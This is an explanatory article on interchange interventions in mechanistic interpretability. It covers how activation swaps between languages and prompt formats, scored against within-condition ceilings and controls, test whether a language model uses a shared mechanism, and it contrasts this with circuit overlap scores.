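# Swapping activations between prompt formats and languages to test whether a language model uses the same mechanism

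## Activations, circuits and interchange interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. One of its standard experiments is the interchange intervention, or swap. A researcher takes an internal state that the network computed for one input, inserts it while the network processes a second input, and checks whether the output changes as a proposed explanation predicts. The two inputs usually differ in a single respect, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Researchers also swap between inputs that differ in surface form, such as an English sentence and its French translation, or an open question and its multiple-choice version. These swaps test whether a language model that handles both forms correctly uses the same internal mechanism for both.

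### Layers and activations

A language model receives a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Almost all such models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model from OpenAI that researchers still study because it is small, has 12 layers, and its vectors have 768 numbers each.

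Each layer adds to the token's vector from the layer below, and the running sum at each position is called the residual stream. The additions come from attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). An attention head weighs the current and earlier positions by relevance and copies information from them to the current one. Each layer has several heads working in parallel. An MLP is a small network that transforms the vector at each position independently, so only attention heads move information between positions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

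An activation, or state, is the vector at one layer and one token position for a given prompt. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary et al., 2025) uses the output of a whole layer, which captures the combined effect of attention and MLP. Researchers who want finer detail use the output of a single attention head. Nobody can tell by looking at 768 values whether they encode that a noun is plural, and a vector that does encode it might still have no influence on the verb.

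### Performing a swap

An interchange intervention tests for that influence. It uses a base prompt, which the model is running, and a source prompt, which supplies the state to insert. For example, the base could be "The keys near the cabinet", which a competent model continues with "are", and the source could be "The key near the cabinet", which it continues with "is". The swap then works as follows.

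1. Run the model on the source prompt and store the activation at the word "key" after an early layer, say layer 2.
2. Run the model on the base prompt up to the same layer.
3. Overwrite the activation at "keys" with the stored one.
4. Let the model finish, so that every later layer computes its result from the altered state.
5. Compare the probabilities of "is" and "are".

If the activation carries the subject's number and the later layers use it to choose the verb, the model now continues the plural sentence with "is". At the moment of the swap, the states at all the other words still come from the base run, so the one vector the researcher replaced must have caused the change.

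Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, ran this experiment in the opposite direction, with singular bases and plural sources. They trained GPT-2 Small models from scratch on slightly altered versions of English, in which a present-tense verb appears in its dictionary form and a special token after it marks singular or plural. They swapped the output of each layer at each token position. The swap worked at the subject up to about layer 3, and at the last token before the marker in later layers. For the model trained on the version closest to English, success rates at those two positions came near 100% after about 1,500 training steps.

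The change of position fits how transformers move information: attention heads carry the number from the subject to the position where the model uses it, and overwriting the subject after that is too late to affect the result. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports a similar shift, from the subject to the final token, in a task where the model must repeat the subject of an active sentence at the end of its passive version. A failed swap at one layer and position is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the variable, so researchers usually test many locations before drawing a conclusion.

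### Scoring the result

A swap needs a prediction, and the prediction comes from a causal variable, a quantity that the proposed explanation treats as determining the output. For agreement the explanation is short: the model computes the subject's number and picks the verb form from it. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the model gives the output that the explanation predicts:

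$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\left|\{\,k : o_k = p_k\,\}\right|}{K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of swaps, $o_k$ is the model's output after swap $k$, and $p_k$ is the output the explanation predicts for that swap. The numerator counts the swaps in which $o_k$ and $p_k$ match.

Whether a score is good depends on how the pairs are chosen. In the experiment by Kallini and colleagues, base and source always differ in number, so a swap with no effect scores close to zero. If a researcher instead draws singular and plural prompts at random, half of the pairs agree in number, and a swap with no effect scores about 50%.

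The measure also ignores the size of the effect. A swap that raises the probability of "is" from 2% to 45% but leaves "are" slightly more likely counts as a failure. Many studies therefore report a continuous quantity as well. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) plots the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the singular and plural verbs against the probability that the model produces either form. The second quantity helps to distinguish a swap that switches the verb's number from one that disrupts the model and leaves both forms unlikely.

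### Origins of the method

The method grew out of work on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, Atticus Geiger and co-workers used an early version in 2020 to explain how transformers generalise on inference problems with negation. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) then gave the procedure a formal theory. The researcher writes down a simple causal model of the task, matches each of its variables with a part of the network, and swaps activations to test whether that part behaves like the variable. Earlier work had relied heavily on probes, small classifiers that try to predict a property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it.

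Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it sums the first two and then adds the third. The base input is 1, 2 and 3, and the source input is 4, 5 and 6. If so, replacing the base's intermediate sum, 3, with the source's, 9, should make the network output 9 + 3 = 12. The network is unlikely to produce 12 by accident, because the base input gives 6 and the source input gives 15. Subject-verb agreement provides a weaker test, because the predicted verb is the one the source prompt would have produced anyway. Swapping the activation at the final position after the last layer will always yield that verb, since it copies over the finished answer, so this result doesn't show how the model computed it.

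The accuracy measure came from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), which trained networks to have a chosen causal structure. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues set out the general theory in *Causal Abstraction* (Journal of Machine Learning Research, 2025). The paper defines when a simple causal model counts as a faithful simplification of a network, exactly or to some degree, and describes a range of interpretability methods in those terms. Many papers call a swap "activation patching". Geiger and colleagues propose to treat this as a synonym for "interchange intervention", but note that some researchers also use "patching" for ablation, which overwrites an activation with zeros, an average or noise. An ablation can show that the model needs a component, while a swap can also test whether inserting a particular value produces the particular new output that researchers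 predicted.

### Swapping part of an activation

A whole activation encodes many variables. The activation at "keys" also encodes which noun it is and where it stands in the sentence, and a swap replaces all of this together. Swapping only some of the 768 numbers doesn't reliably isolate one variable, because networks can spread a variable over many numbers and use each number for several variables.

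*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a tiny network that computes logical "and". The network adds the values of its two hidden neurons, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is positive. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron's value depends on both inputs. The hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94 for the base input (false, true), and 0.60 and 1.28 for the source input (true, true). Replacing the base's first input with the source's should change the answer to "true". But copying the first neuron's value from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer stays "false". The network does represent its first input separately, but along a direction at an angle to both neurons.

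Distributed alignment search (DAS), which the same paper introduced, looks for such directions. In the simplest case it trains a single vector $w$ of length 1 and swaps only the component of the activation that lies along it:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \left(w\cdot h_{\text{source}} - w\cdot h_{\text{base}}\right)w$$

The product $w\cdot h$ measures how far an activation $h$ extends along $w$. The formula replaces the base's value in that direction with the source's and leaves everything perpendicular to $w$ unchanged. In the tiny network, $w$ is (0.94, 0.34), and the base has value 0 along $w$ while the source has value 1. The new hidden values are therefore 0.60 and 1.28, the total is 0.08, and the answer changes to "true". For a variable that needs several dimensions, DAS trains a rotation of the activation, swaps a block of the rotated coordinates, and rotates the result back.

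To train $w$, a researcher collects pairs of base and source prompts, along with the output that the hypothesis predicts for each pair. Gradient descent then adjusts $w$ until swaps along it produce those outputs as often as possible, while the model's weights stay frozen. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model, and replaced the manual search for the number of dimensions with a number learned during training.

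DAS can perform much better than swapping individual neurons. Geiger and colleagues trained a network to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation (equal or unequal). They tested the hypothesis that the network first computes whether the objects in each pair are equal. A search over groups of neurons reached an accuracy of at most 60%, barely above the 50% expected from a swap with no effect, while DAS reached 100%.

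DAS searches so freely that it can appear to find a mechanism even in an untrained network. When the same researchers applied it to networks with random weights, it failed in small ones, but its accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of causal methods on linguistic tasks, therefore added control tasks to its comparison, and DAS still performed very well.

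A perfect score can also mislead about which variable the direction holds. In a model that Geiger and colleagues had fine-tuned for language inference, DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like the variable "the first word entails the second", as "dog" entails "mammal". But a further rotation split that subspace almost completely into representations of the two words' identities, so the model had stored both words there without yet reducing them to a single relation.

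### Finding a circuit

Swapping activations at one location doesn't show which components put the information there or which ones use it. A circuit is the set of components and connections said to produce a behaviour. To find one, researchers commonly patch the output of one attention head or MLP at a time and record how much the model's preference for the correct verb changes. Components with a large effect are candidates for the circuit. For example, *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) identifies two heads in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, whose outputs favour the correct English verb form. One is in layer 13 and the other is in layer 17.

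Patching a head also changes everything that depends on it downstream, so the head's effect on the output may be indirect. Path patching separates direct and indirect effects by passing a component's altered output to a chosen receiver while holding other components at their base values. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) combines both techniques to trace how models resolve plural pronouns. Once the candidate components and their connections have been identified, a final check cuts every other connection in the model. Geiger and colleagues (2025) define a circuit as a minimal set of connections that is enough to preserve the behaviour.

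### The same task in two conditions

Everything so far has been in English. A condition is the surface form in which a task is posed, such as its language, its template, or whether it offers answer options. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) tests agreement in many languages with closely matched sentences. It contrasts "The man near the cabinet is" with "The men near the cabinet are" in English, and "L'uomo vicino alla tavola è" with "Gli uomini vicino alla tavola sono" in Italian. The languages compared must express the same distinction. Chinese has no grammatical number to test, and *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) notes that Swedish does not change its present-tense verbs for person in the contexts under study.

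A model that gets both the English and the Italian verbs right may compute one variable for grammatical number from either language and use it to choose both verbs. Or it may have learned two procedures, each with its own attention heads and its own direction for "plural", that give matching answers. Accuracy is the same in both cases, and counting the components that the two circuits share may not tell us which is true. Replacing the singular that the model computes from "The man" with the plural it computes from "Gli uomini", and checking whether "is" becomes "are", would settle the question.

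## What a shared-mechanism hypothesis predicts when activations are swapped

The prediction that "is" will become "are" follows from a small causal model with two variables, the content and the condition. The content is what the model has to work out in both conditions, such as the number of the subject, the concept to translate or the task to perform. Suppose the base is the English singular "The key near the cabinet", which the model continues with "is", and the source is the French plural "Les clés près de l'armoire", which it continues with "sont". Under the shared-mechanism hypothesis, the model computes the subject's number $N$ in the same way from either language and combines it with the language $L$ to choose the verb $V$:

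$$V = g(N, L)$$

The function $g$ has four values: "is" and "are" for English, "est" and "sont" for French. Swapping $N$ alone takes the plural from the source and keeps the English of the base, so the model should produce

$$g(N_{\text{source}}, L_{\text{base}}) = g(\text{plural}, \text{English}) = \text{are}$$

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls such a prediction the counterfactual label. Neither prompt alone would make the model output "are", so this test is harder to pass by accident than a swap between two English prompts.

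If the mechanisms are separate, each language's rule for choosing the verb uses only that language's number variable. Activations from a French prompt can then supply only the French number, which does not affect the choice between "is" and "are".

The same reasoning applies to formats. Suppose the source is the open question "What is the capital of France?" and the base is a multiple-choice question about the capital of Italy, with Paris as option A and Rome as option B. If both formats share a variable for the answer, putting the source's value into the base run should change the output from "B" to "A". If the swap merely copied the source's output, the model would answer "Paris".

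### Rival hypotheses

There are other possibilities besides shared and separate mechanisms. The inserted state may already contain the conjugated French verb, or it may push the output in the same direction whether the source's subject is singular or plural. The table lists the predictions for the English base "The key near the cabinet", first with a plural French source and then with a singular one.

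| Hypothesis | Source "Les clés près de l'armoire" | Source "La clé près de l'armoire" |
|---|---|---|
| Shared mechanism | "are" | "is" |
| Separate mechanisms | "is", or a broken output | "is", or a broken output |
| Copying of the source's answer | "sont" | "est" |
| Generic signal | the same change for both sources, for example to "are" | the same change for both sources, for example to "are" |

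An output is broken when neither English verb is likely any more because the French state has overwritten something needed to complete the English sentence. A generic signal can arise if, for instance, inserting any French state happens to make "are" more likely.

The results single out a shared mechanism only if the model produces "are" with the plural source and "is" with the singular source. A generic signal would also produce "are" with the plural source, and separate mechanisms would also produce "is" with the singular one.

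Swapping activations at the final position in a late layer copies the verb the model has already selected, so a French answer is compatible with a shared mechanism. Researchers have to look for "are" as the output of swaps at earlier layers, before the model has selected a word.

Recording only whether the output is "are" would hide these differences. The relevant outcomes are "is", "are", "est" and "sont", and an "est" after a plural French source would mean that the swap had changed the language but not the number. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) measured every combination of content and language. In one experiment, their source prompt asked for the Italian word for "book" and their base prompt for the Chinese word for "lemon", so they measured the probabilities of both concepts in both languages. They added up the probabilities of all the words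 for a concept, since French, for example, has both "magasin" and "boutique" for "shop". They also made sure that words for different outcomes never began with the same token.

If the model clearly predicts "are" after the swap, its later layers can use a plural from French to choose an English verb. This doesn't show that the same attention heads found the plural in both languages, so part of the hypothesis remains untested. Kumon and Yanaka (2026) raise this objection to studies of the residual stream in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, because different heads may produce similar vectors there. They also swap the outputs of individual heads and MLPs.

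### Three ways to intervene

Researchers can insert the whole French state, work with a single direction or subspace, or add the difference between two French states. The choice matters because an activation can record the language as well as the number. A simple assumption makes the designs easier to compare, namely that the two contributions add up. If $h(n, L)$ is the state at one layer and position for number $n$ and language $L$, then

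$$h(n, L) \approx c + u_n + v_L$$

Here $c$ is the same for all the prompts, $u_n$ depends only on the number, and $v_L$ depends only on the language. Dumas and colleagues consider a sum of this kind for concepts and languages. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, Ray and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to code, with separate terms for the function a program computes, its programming language, and its implementation strategy, such as recursion.

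A whole-state swap overwrites the base's activation with the source's:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{source}} \approx c + u_{\text{plural}} + v_{\text{French}}$$

The two positions must play the same role in their prompts, so the state at "clés" should replace the state at "key", wherever each word appears.

This design requires no training and no guess about which part of the vector holds the number. But it moves the language along with the number, so the model will produce "are" only if the later layers get the language from other positions, which still hold English states. The design therefore tests whether the model can use a complete French state at this location while processing an English sentence.

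A subspace swap is more selective because it uses the DAS formula to replace only the component along a direction $w$, here one that represents number. If $w$ is perpendicular to the language contribution, the base keeps its English part and takes the plural value from the French source. The swap then tests whether English and French store number along the same direction and with the same values. However, a direction trained only on English pairs need not be perpendicular to the language contribution, because language never varies in those pairs. If it isn't, a swap from a French source also shifts the base along $w$ by an unwanted $w\cdot(v_{\text{French}} - v_{\text{English}})$.

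One solution is to carry only the direction across. The researcher learns $w$ from English pairs and then uses it to swap between two French prompts:

$$h^{\text{Fr}}_{\text{new}} = h^{\text{Fr}}_{\text{base}} + \left(w_{\text{En}}\cdot h^{\text{Fr}}_{\text{source}} - w_{\text{En}}\cdot h^{\text{Fr}}_{\text{base}}\right)w_{\text{En}}$$

This design moves no activation between languages. Both French states contain the same language contribution, so it cancels in the bracket. A plural source should now change the verb in a singular French sentence from "est" to "sont". *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* uses this design between languages, and *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) uses it between sentence types within English.

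Using a direction found in English to swap values between French sentences tests whether both languages use that direction for number, but not whether they use the same values along it. Suppose the model stores the English plural as a positive value and the French plural as a negative one. Swaps between French sentences would still work, but inserting the French plural value into an English sentence with a singular subject would leave the model treating the subject as singular.

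The remaining design adds a difference between French states to the English state:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \bar h(\text{plural}, \text{French}) - \bar h(\text{singular}, \text{French})$$

The bars stand for averages over many prompts. Under the additive assumption, $c$ and $v_{\text{French}}$ appear in both averages and cancel, which leaves

$$h_{\text{new}} \approx c + u_{\text{plural}} + v_{\text{English}}$$

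This is the state of an English plural. The design tests whether going from singular to plural changes the state by the same amount and in the same direction in both languages.

Christensen and colleagues give the example of a prompt for Python code that sums a number's digits. An edit estimated entirely from other programming languages should change the task to multiplying the digits, still in Python. In their experiments, they average such edits over several languages, excluding the language of the prompt being edited, and compare the result with an edit estimated from that language alone. They also stop the model from rereading the task description, which would still name the original function. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* uses a related method, taking a direction for grammatical number found in English and adding it to activations from Spanish text.

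A difference edit depends heavily on the additive assumption. If the French plural has a component specific to that combination of number and language, the edit carries it into English, even if the difference is averaged over French prompts. In one case from Christensen and colleagues, an edit from Haskell gave a Java program a Haskell-like structure. The edit also adds the same difference whatever the base's number, so it would push an English sentence that is already plural beyond the usual plural value, whereas a swap would leave that value unchanged.

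Small made-up vectors can illustrate the difference between shared and separate mechanisms. In the shared mechanism, the state has one coordinate for number (−1 for singular, 1 for plural) and one for language (−1 for English, 1 for French). In the separate mechanisms, the state has coordinates for English number, French number and language, and the number coordinate for the language not in use is 0. The English singular is then (−1, −1) in the shared mechanism and (−1, 0, −1) in the separate ones. The French plural is (1, 1) in the shared mechanism and (0, 1, 1) in the separate ones.

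| Intervention | Shared mechanism | Separate mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Whole French plural state into English singular | (1, 1): "sont", or "are" if the language comes from other positions | (0, 1, 1): "sont", or no English number if the language comes from other positions |
| French plural into English singular, only along the English number direction | (1, −1): "are" | (0, 0, −1): no English number |
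| French plural into French singular, only along the English number direction | (1, 1): "sont" | (0, −1, 1): "est", no change |
| French plural minus French singular, added to English singular | (1, −1): "are" | (−1, 2, −1): "is", no change |

The whole-state swap can't distinguish shared from separate mechanisms if the later layers take the language from the swapped vector, because both then give "sont". Separate mechanisms have two possible outcomes because the result depends on how the swap is done. Adding a French difference leaves the English number intact, so the verb stays the same. Inserting a French value erases the English number, so the model has no basis for choosing between "is" and "are".

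### Scoring against a ceiling

A failed swap is weak evidence about the mechanism if the model cannot do the task. Researchers therefore keep only prompts that the model completes correctly, and for a swap between conditions, it must succeed in both. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies this filter to separate cases where the explanation fails from cases where the model fails at the task. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* also requires that the competing verb forms differ only in their last token, and it includes a language for a given model only if at least 50 prompts remain. These rules reduced the number of languages from 34 to 29. Results from filtered prompts describe how the model succeeds and may not hold for prompts it gets wrong.

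Even with competent models, the success rate of a swap between conditions needs to be compared with that of the same swap within one condition, the within-condition ceiling. Suppose 60% of swaps from French into English produce the predicted verb. If swaps between two English prompts at the same location succeed 62% of the time, activations from French prompts work almost as well as those from English prompts. If the English swaps succeed 98% of the time, much of the effect depends on the language.

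Swaps within each language help establish the largest effect to expect from swaps between languages. English-to-English swaps show whether the location controls the English verb, and French-to-French swaps show whether the French state contains grammatical number in a usable form. If either fails, a failed French-to-English swap is not evidence against a shared mechanism.

A continuous score can use the same comparison. Let $\Delta$ be the model's raw score for "are" minus its raw score for "is", before it converts the scores into probabilities. The recovery is the part of the gap between the English singular and the English plural that the swap closes:

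$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{swap}} - \Delta_{\text{singular}}}{\Delta_{\text{plural}} - \Delta_{\text{singular}}}$$

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* uses essentially this formula for swaps within each language. A value of 0 means the swap had no effect on the choice, and 1 means the singular sentence behaves like an ordinary plural one. Suppose $\Delta$ is −4 for the singular sentence and 4 for the plural. If a French source raises the singular sentence's $\Delta$ to 2, the recovery is 0.75. If an English source raises it to 3.2, the recovery is 0.9, so the French source has about 83% of the English source's effect. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* likewise divides the effect of a transferred direction by its effect in the language that supplied it.

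The ceiling is only a reference value. Christensen and colleagues note that edits estimated within one language don't set an upper limit on performance. For example, an average over several languages may contain less noise and work better. If a score is well above the ceiling, the researcher should still check what the swap transferred.

Swaps between conditions need to be scored separately from swaps within a condition. Suppose a researcher draws pairs at random from equal numbers of English and French prompts, with singular and plural equally common, and the model uses completely separate mechanisms for the two languages. Swaps within a language always succeed. Swaps between languages have no effect, but half of them count as successes because the base and source prompts happen to agree in number. The overall accuracy is 75%, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence that a shared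 mechanism explains the model's behavior fairly well.

Li and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 Small to evaluate the formula "(A and B) or C". Swaps along a direction partway through the model, which they had matched to the final answer, were about 78% accurate. They then searched for large groups of inputs in which the swap worked for at least 98% of pairs. The inputs fell into two groups, with high accuracy within each and low accuracy between them. "A and B" was always false in one group, so the answer depended on C alone, and always true in the other. The hypothesis was therefore missing a variable, the value of "A and B", which couldn't be seen from the overall accuracy alone. In a test with two languages, high accuracy within each language and low accuracy between them would suggest that the languages don't share the variable, at least at the location tested.

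The links in that analysis required success in both directions, and the same standard makes sense for languages. French-to-English swaps can succeed where English-to-French swaps fail. For example, English uses "see" in both "we see" and "you see", while French uses "voyons" and "voyez". An English state might therefore lack a distinction that French requires, even though a French state contains everything needed for English. Success in only one direction would then be evidence of partial sharing.

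### Controls

Most controls replace the source and keep the base, the location and the scoring the same. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026), a study of transferring activations from one model to another, follows the rule that each control should isolate one rival explanation. For the English base "The key near the cabinet", useful controls include:

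- The base's own state. Inserting it should change nothing, and any change points to an error in the code. In the cross-model study, accuracy was 8.84% both with and without this insertion.
- A random vector of the same length as the usual state. If it also produces "are", the effect comes from the size of the disturbance. In the cross-model study, random vectors reduced accuracy to zero, so a vector of the right size was not enough to produce correct answers.
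- A French source with the same content, "La clé près de l'armoire". The verb should stay "is". A change to "are" would mean that the French state disturbs the sentence or carries a generic signal.
- A French source with different content, "Les clés près de l'armoire". The verb should change to "are", and the effect should be clearly larger than with the singular source.
- An unrelated French source, such as a sentence about the weather. It should not move the verb systematically toward either form.

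*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), which tests claims about the roles of attention heads, states the general standard that the effect must exceed these matched controls, not just differ from the unmodified run. Its controls also include a source that has the same answer as the base but requires a different computation. If that source shifts the output as much as the intended one, the swap has transferred something linked to the answer, or a broad change of context, instead of the computation.

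The hypothesis determines whether a source with different content should work. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) inserts states from a run with step-by-step reasoning into a run without it. It also takes the source from a different question, to separate a general reasoning signal from the numbers and names in one problem. If that worked, it would support the hypothesis of a general signal. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) studies prompts that override a word's usual meaning. Its hypothesis concerns content specific to each item, so states from other items should fail. States from the same item restored at least nearly all of the effect in all five models, while states from other items had a negative effect on average. In the agreement example, the source's number should matter but its noun shouldn't, so "Les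 livres" should work as well as "Les clés".

Unrelated sources can differ from the intended one to varying degrees. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) keeps the rule that a prompt demonstrates but draws a new random set of tokens to demonstrate it, which shows how much of the effect depends on particular tokens. It also swaps the same number of attention heads from outside the proposed circuit. Kumon and Yanaka use a different task. Alongside their grammatical sentences, they include "Paris is the capital of", which should be completed with "France", and they keep the distance between the relevant words similar. If the same components mattered equally for both tasks, they would probably be moving information forward in general rather than processing grammar.

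For learned directions, researchers also vary the output words. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* pairs "The man beside the car" and "The men beside the car" with the meaningless continuations "dog" and "run". A direction for number should have no effect on the choice between these two. Another control uses grammatical continuations that did not occur in training, for which the direction should still work. This second control guards against a direction that depends on particular training words, which is a real risk. When Kumon and Yanaka tested DAS on vocabulary absent from training, its results varied considerably, while ordinary swaps gave consistent results.

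### Same-emotion and different-emotion swaps

A study of emotion shows how much the conclusion can depend on using a source text whose content differs from the target's. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) asked whether language models recognise emotions from a situation or only from words such as "devastated" and "furious". The model had to choose among eight emotions, both for texts containing such words and for scenes without them, such as a table set for two with one plate untouched and a small urn nearby. Keeman stored the model's state at the colon after "Answer" for a text with emotion words and inserted it at the same point in the prompt for a scene without them.

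When both texts expressed the same emotion, swaps succeeded in 75–87.5% of cases at the best layers, with 8 pairs per model, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Swaps between different emotions, for example from a text about rage into a scene of grief, succeeded in 100% of cases, with 17 pairs. Keeman concludes that the swaps transferred emotional intensity, a signal that the text is emotionally significant, rather than the particular emotion. On this account, the model took the emotion itself from the scene. This is the generic signal from the table of predictions. The same-emotion swaps could not have revealed it, because their results would also fit a model that represents grief in the same way whether a text names it or only implies it.

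Swaps between two scenes without emotion words succeeded in only 44.6–62.5% of cases, well below the rate for swaps from texts that name an emotion. A shared variable for the emotion would not by itself explain why states from a different condition work better. But texts that name an emotion may produce a clearer signal, since swaps within that set succeeded in 75–87.5% of cases.

The evidence for intensity is weaker than it looks from the percentages. A rate of 87.5% in 8 pairs is 7 successes and one failure, and the confidence intervals overlap, at 53–98% for same-emotion swaps and 82–100% for different-emotion swaps. The 12.5% baseline is also too low for same-emotion pairs, because the predicted answer is already correct for the scene, so a swap with no effect could score well.

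A more basic problem is that Keeman describes success as a shift in the model's answer toward the source's emotion. Taken literally, a rate of 100% would mean that the rage text moved the model's answer from grief toward rage, so the particular emotion had transferred. But the conclusion about intensity requires the model to have named the scene's own emotion. Counting "grief", "rage" and all other answers separately would show which reading is right.

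## Why a swap tests more than an overlap score

Researchers often compare two mechanisms without moving any activations between conditions. For example, they find one circuit for English agreement and another for French agreement, then count the parts that appear in both. But two circuits can share many parts and still be different mechanisms, or share few and be the same one, because a list of parts leaves out the signals that pass between them.

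### Overlap scores

Researchers call a circuit's components nodes and its connections edges. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges. The overlap score of two circuits $A$ and $B$, which many papers call intersection over union (IoU) or Jaccard similarity, is

$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

$A$ and $B$ are sets of nodes for node overlap and sets of edges for edge overlap. If the English and French circuits have 100 edges each and share 60, they have 140 distinct edges in total, so the edge overlap is 60/140, or about 0.43.

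Edge overlap is a stricter measure than node overlap, because two circuits can contain the same heads but connect them differently. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) compared circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 Small. Every pair had a node overlap of about 0.25 or more, even when the tasks were unrelated, while edge overlap was often between 0.05 and 0.15.

The overlap score also depends on the sizes of the circuits, as Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle note in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025). Across the five models they studied, the circuit for subject-verb agreement contained 0.71% of the edges on average, and the circuit for naming the colour of a described object contained 3.00%. Even if the larger circuit included all of the smaller one, their overlap score would be only about 0.24.

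Two circuits that each contain a random 5% of a model's edges would have an expected overlap score of about 0.03 by chance. A score well above chance may reflect parts that the model needs for almost any text. In the 2025 study, every circuit for every task included all of the model's MLPs, and most of what the circuits had in common was connections between MLPs.

### Cross-task faithfulness

Cross-task faithfulness adds an intervention to the comparison. It measures how well the circuit for one task preserves the model's behaviour on another when the researcher disables everything outside that circuit. For example, a researcher could run French agreement prompts with only the English agreement circuit active, then compare the outputs with those of the full model.

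1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "Les clés près de l'armoire", and on a corrupted one, "La clé près de l'armoire", and store the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again. Edges in the English circuit carry their usual signals, and all other edges carry the stored values from the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how strongly the model still prefers "sont" to "est".

If $m$ is the model's score for "sont" minus its score for "est", the faithfulness of the English circuit on French is

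$$F = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If $m$ is 4 for the clean prompt, −4 for the corrupted one, and 2 when only the English circuit carries clean signals, then $F$ is 0.75. $F$ can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out parts that work against the correct answer, and fall below 0 if the circuit gives a lower $m$ than the corrupted prompt does.

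Both prompts here are French, so this is not a swap between languages, though it looks much like one. As Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano point out in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026), the procedure transfers a list of edges from one task to the other, but no activations. It tests whether the parts that matter in English are enough for French when they carry French signals.

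### The missing signals

A component writes by adding a vector to the residual stream, and a later component reads that vector when its weights respond to it. The case for swapping activations rests on the difference between having the same components and using the same signals:

1. An overlap score depends only on which parts matter in each condition.
2. A mechanism also includes what those parts write and how later parts read it. One attention head can write "plural" as one vector in English and as a different vector in French.
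3. The shared-mechanism hypothesis is partly a claim about these vectors. It predicts that the parts that choose the English verb can use a plural computed from French.
4. Neither overlap nor cross-task faithfulness tests this prediction, because English readers receive only English signals and French readers receive only French ones.
5. A swap between the languages gives the English readers a French signal, and the choice of verb shows whether they can use it.

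Comparing the vectors directly, for example by measuring the angle between the English and French directions for "plural", is useful but does not replace the swap. The later parts of the model that use a vector may respond to only a small part of it. Two vectors can therefore be almost parallel but differ in that part, or look quite different but have the same effect.

### Two toy models

Two small models show that overlap can be high when the mechanisms differ and low when the mechanism is the same. In each model, the state at the final position has two coordinates, $s = (s_1, s_2)$, and an MLP converts the state into a preference between two verb forms. Let $D_{\text{En}}$ be the score for "are" minus the score for "is", and $D_{\text{Fr}}$ the score for "sont" minus the score for "est". The models get the language from other positions, so the choice for an English sentence is always between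 "is" and "are".

In the two-reader model, a single attention head writes the subject's number for both languages, but it uses a different coordinate for each.

| Subject | English state | French state |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Plural | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

The MLP contains two readers, one neuron for each language:

$$D_{\text{En}} = s_1, \qquad D_{\text{Fr}} = s_2$$

The English circuit consists of the head, the MLP, and the edges connecting the input to the head, the head to the MLP, and the MLP to the output. The French circuit is identical, so node and edge overlap are both 1. Cross-task faithfulness is also 1, because the English circuit contains everything the French task requires. Swaps within each language work perfectly.

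Inserting the French plural state into the English singular sentence changes the state from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), so $D_{\text{En}}$ becomes 0 and the model has no preference between "is" and "are". Inserting the French singular state instead gives (0, −1), and $D_{\text{En}}$ is again 0, so whether the source is singular or plural has no effect on the English verb. By the recovery formula, both swaps close half of the gap between singular and plural, which would look like partial success to a researcher who tried only the plural source.

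If the head wrote (±1, 0) in both languages and the MLP read $s_1$ for both, the swap would succeed. Overlap and cross-task faithfulness would still be 1, so neither score distinguishes this model from the previous one.

Treating each neuron as a separate node would reveal the two readers in this example. This works less reliably in real networks, where a variable may not correspond to a single neuron.

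The two-writer model has the opposite structure. One attention head responds only to English subjects and another only to French ones, but both write −1 for singular and 1 for plural in the first coordinate. A single reader serves both languages:

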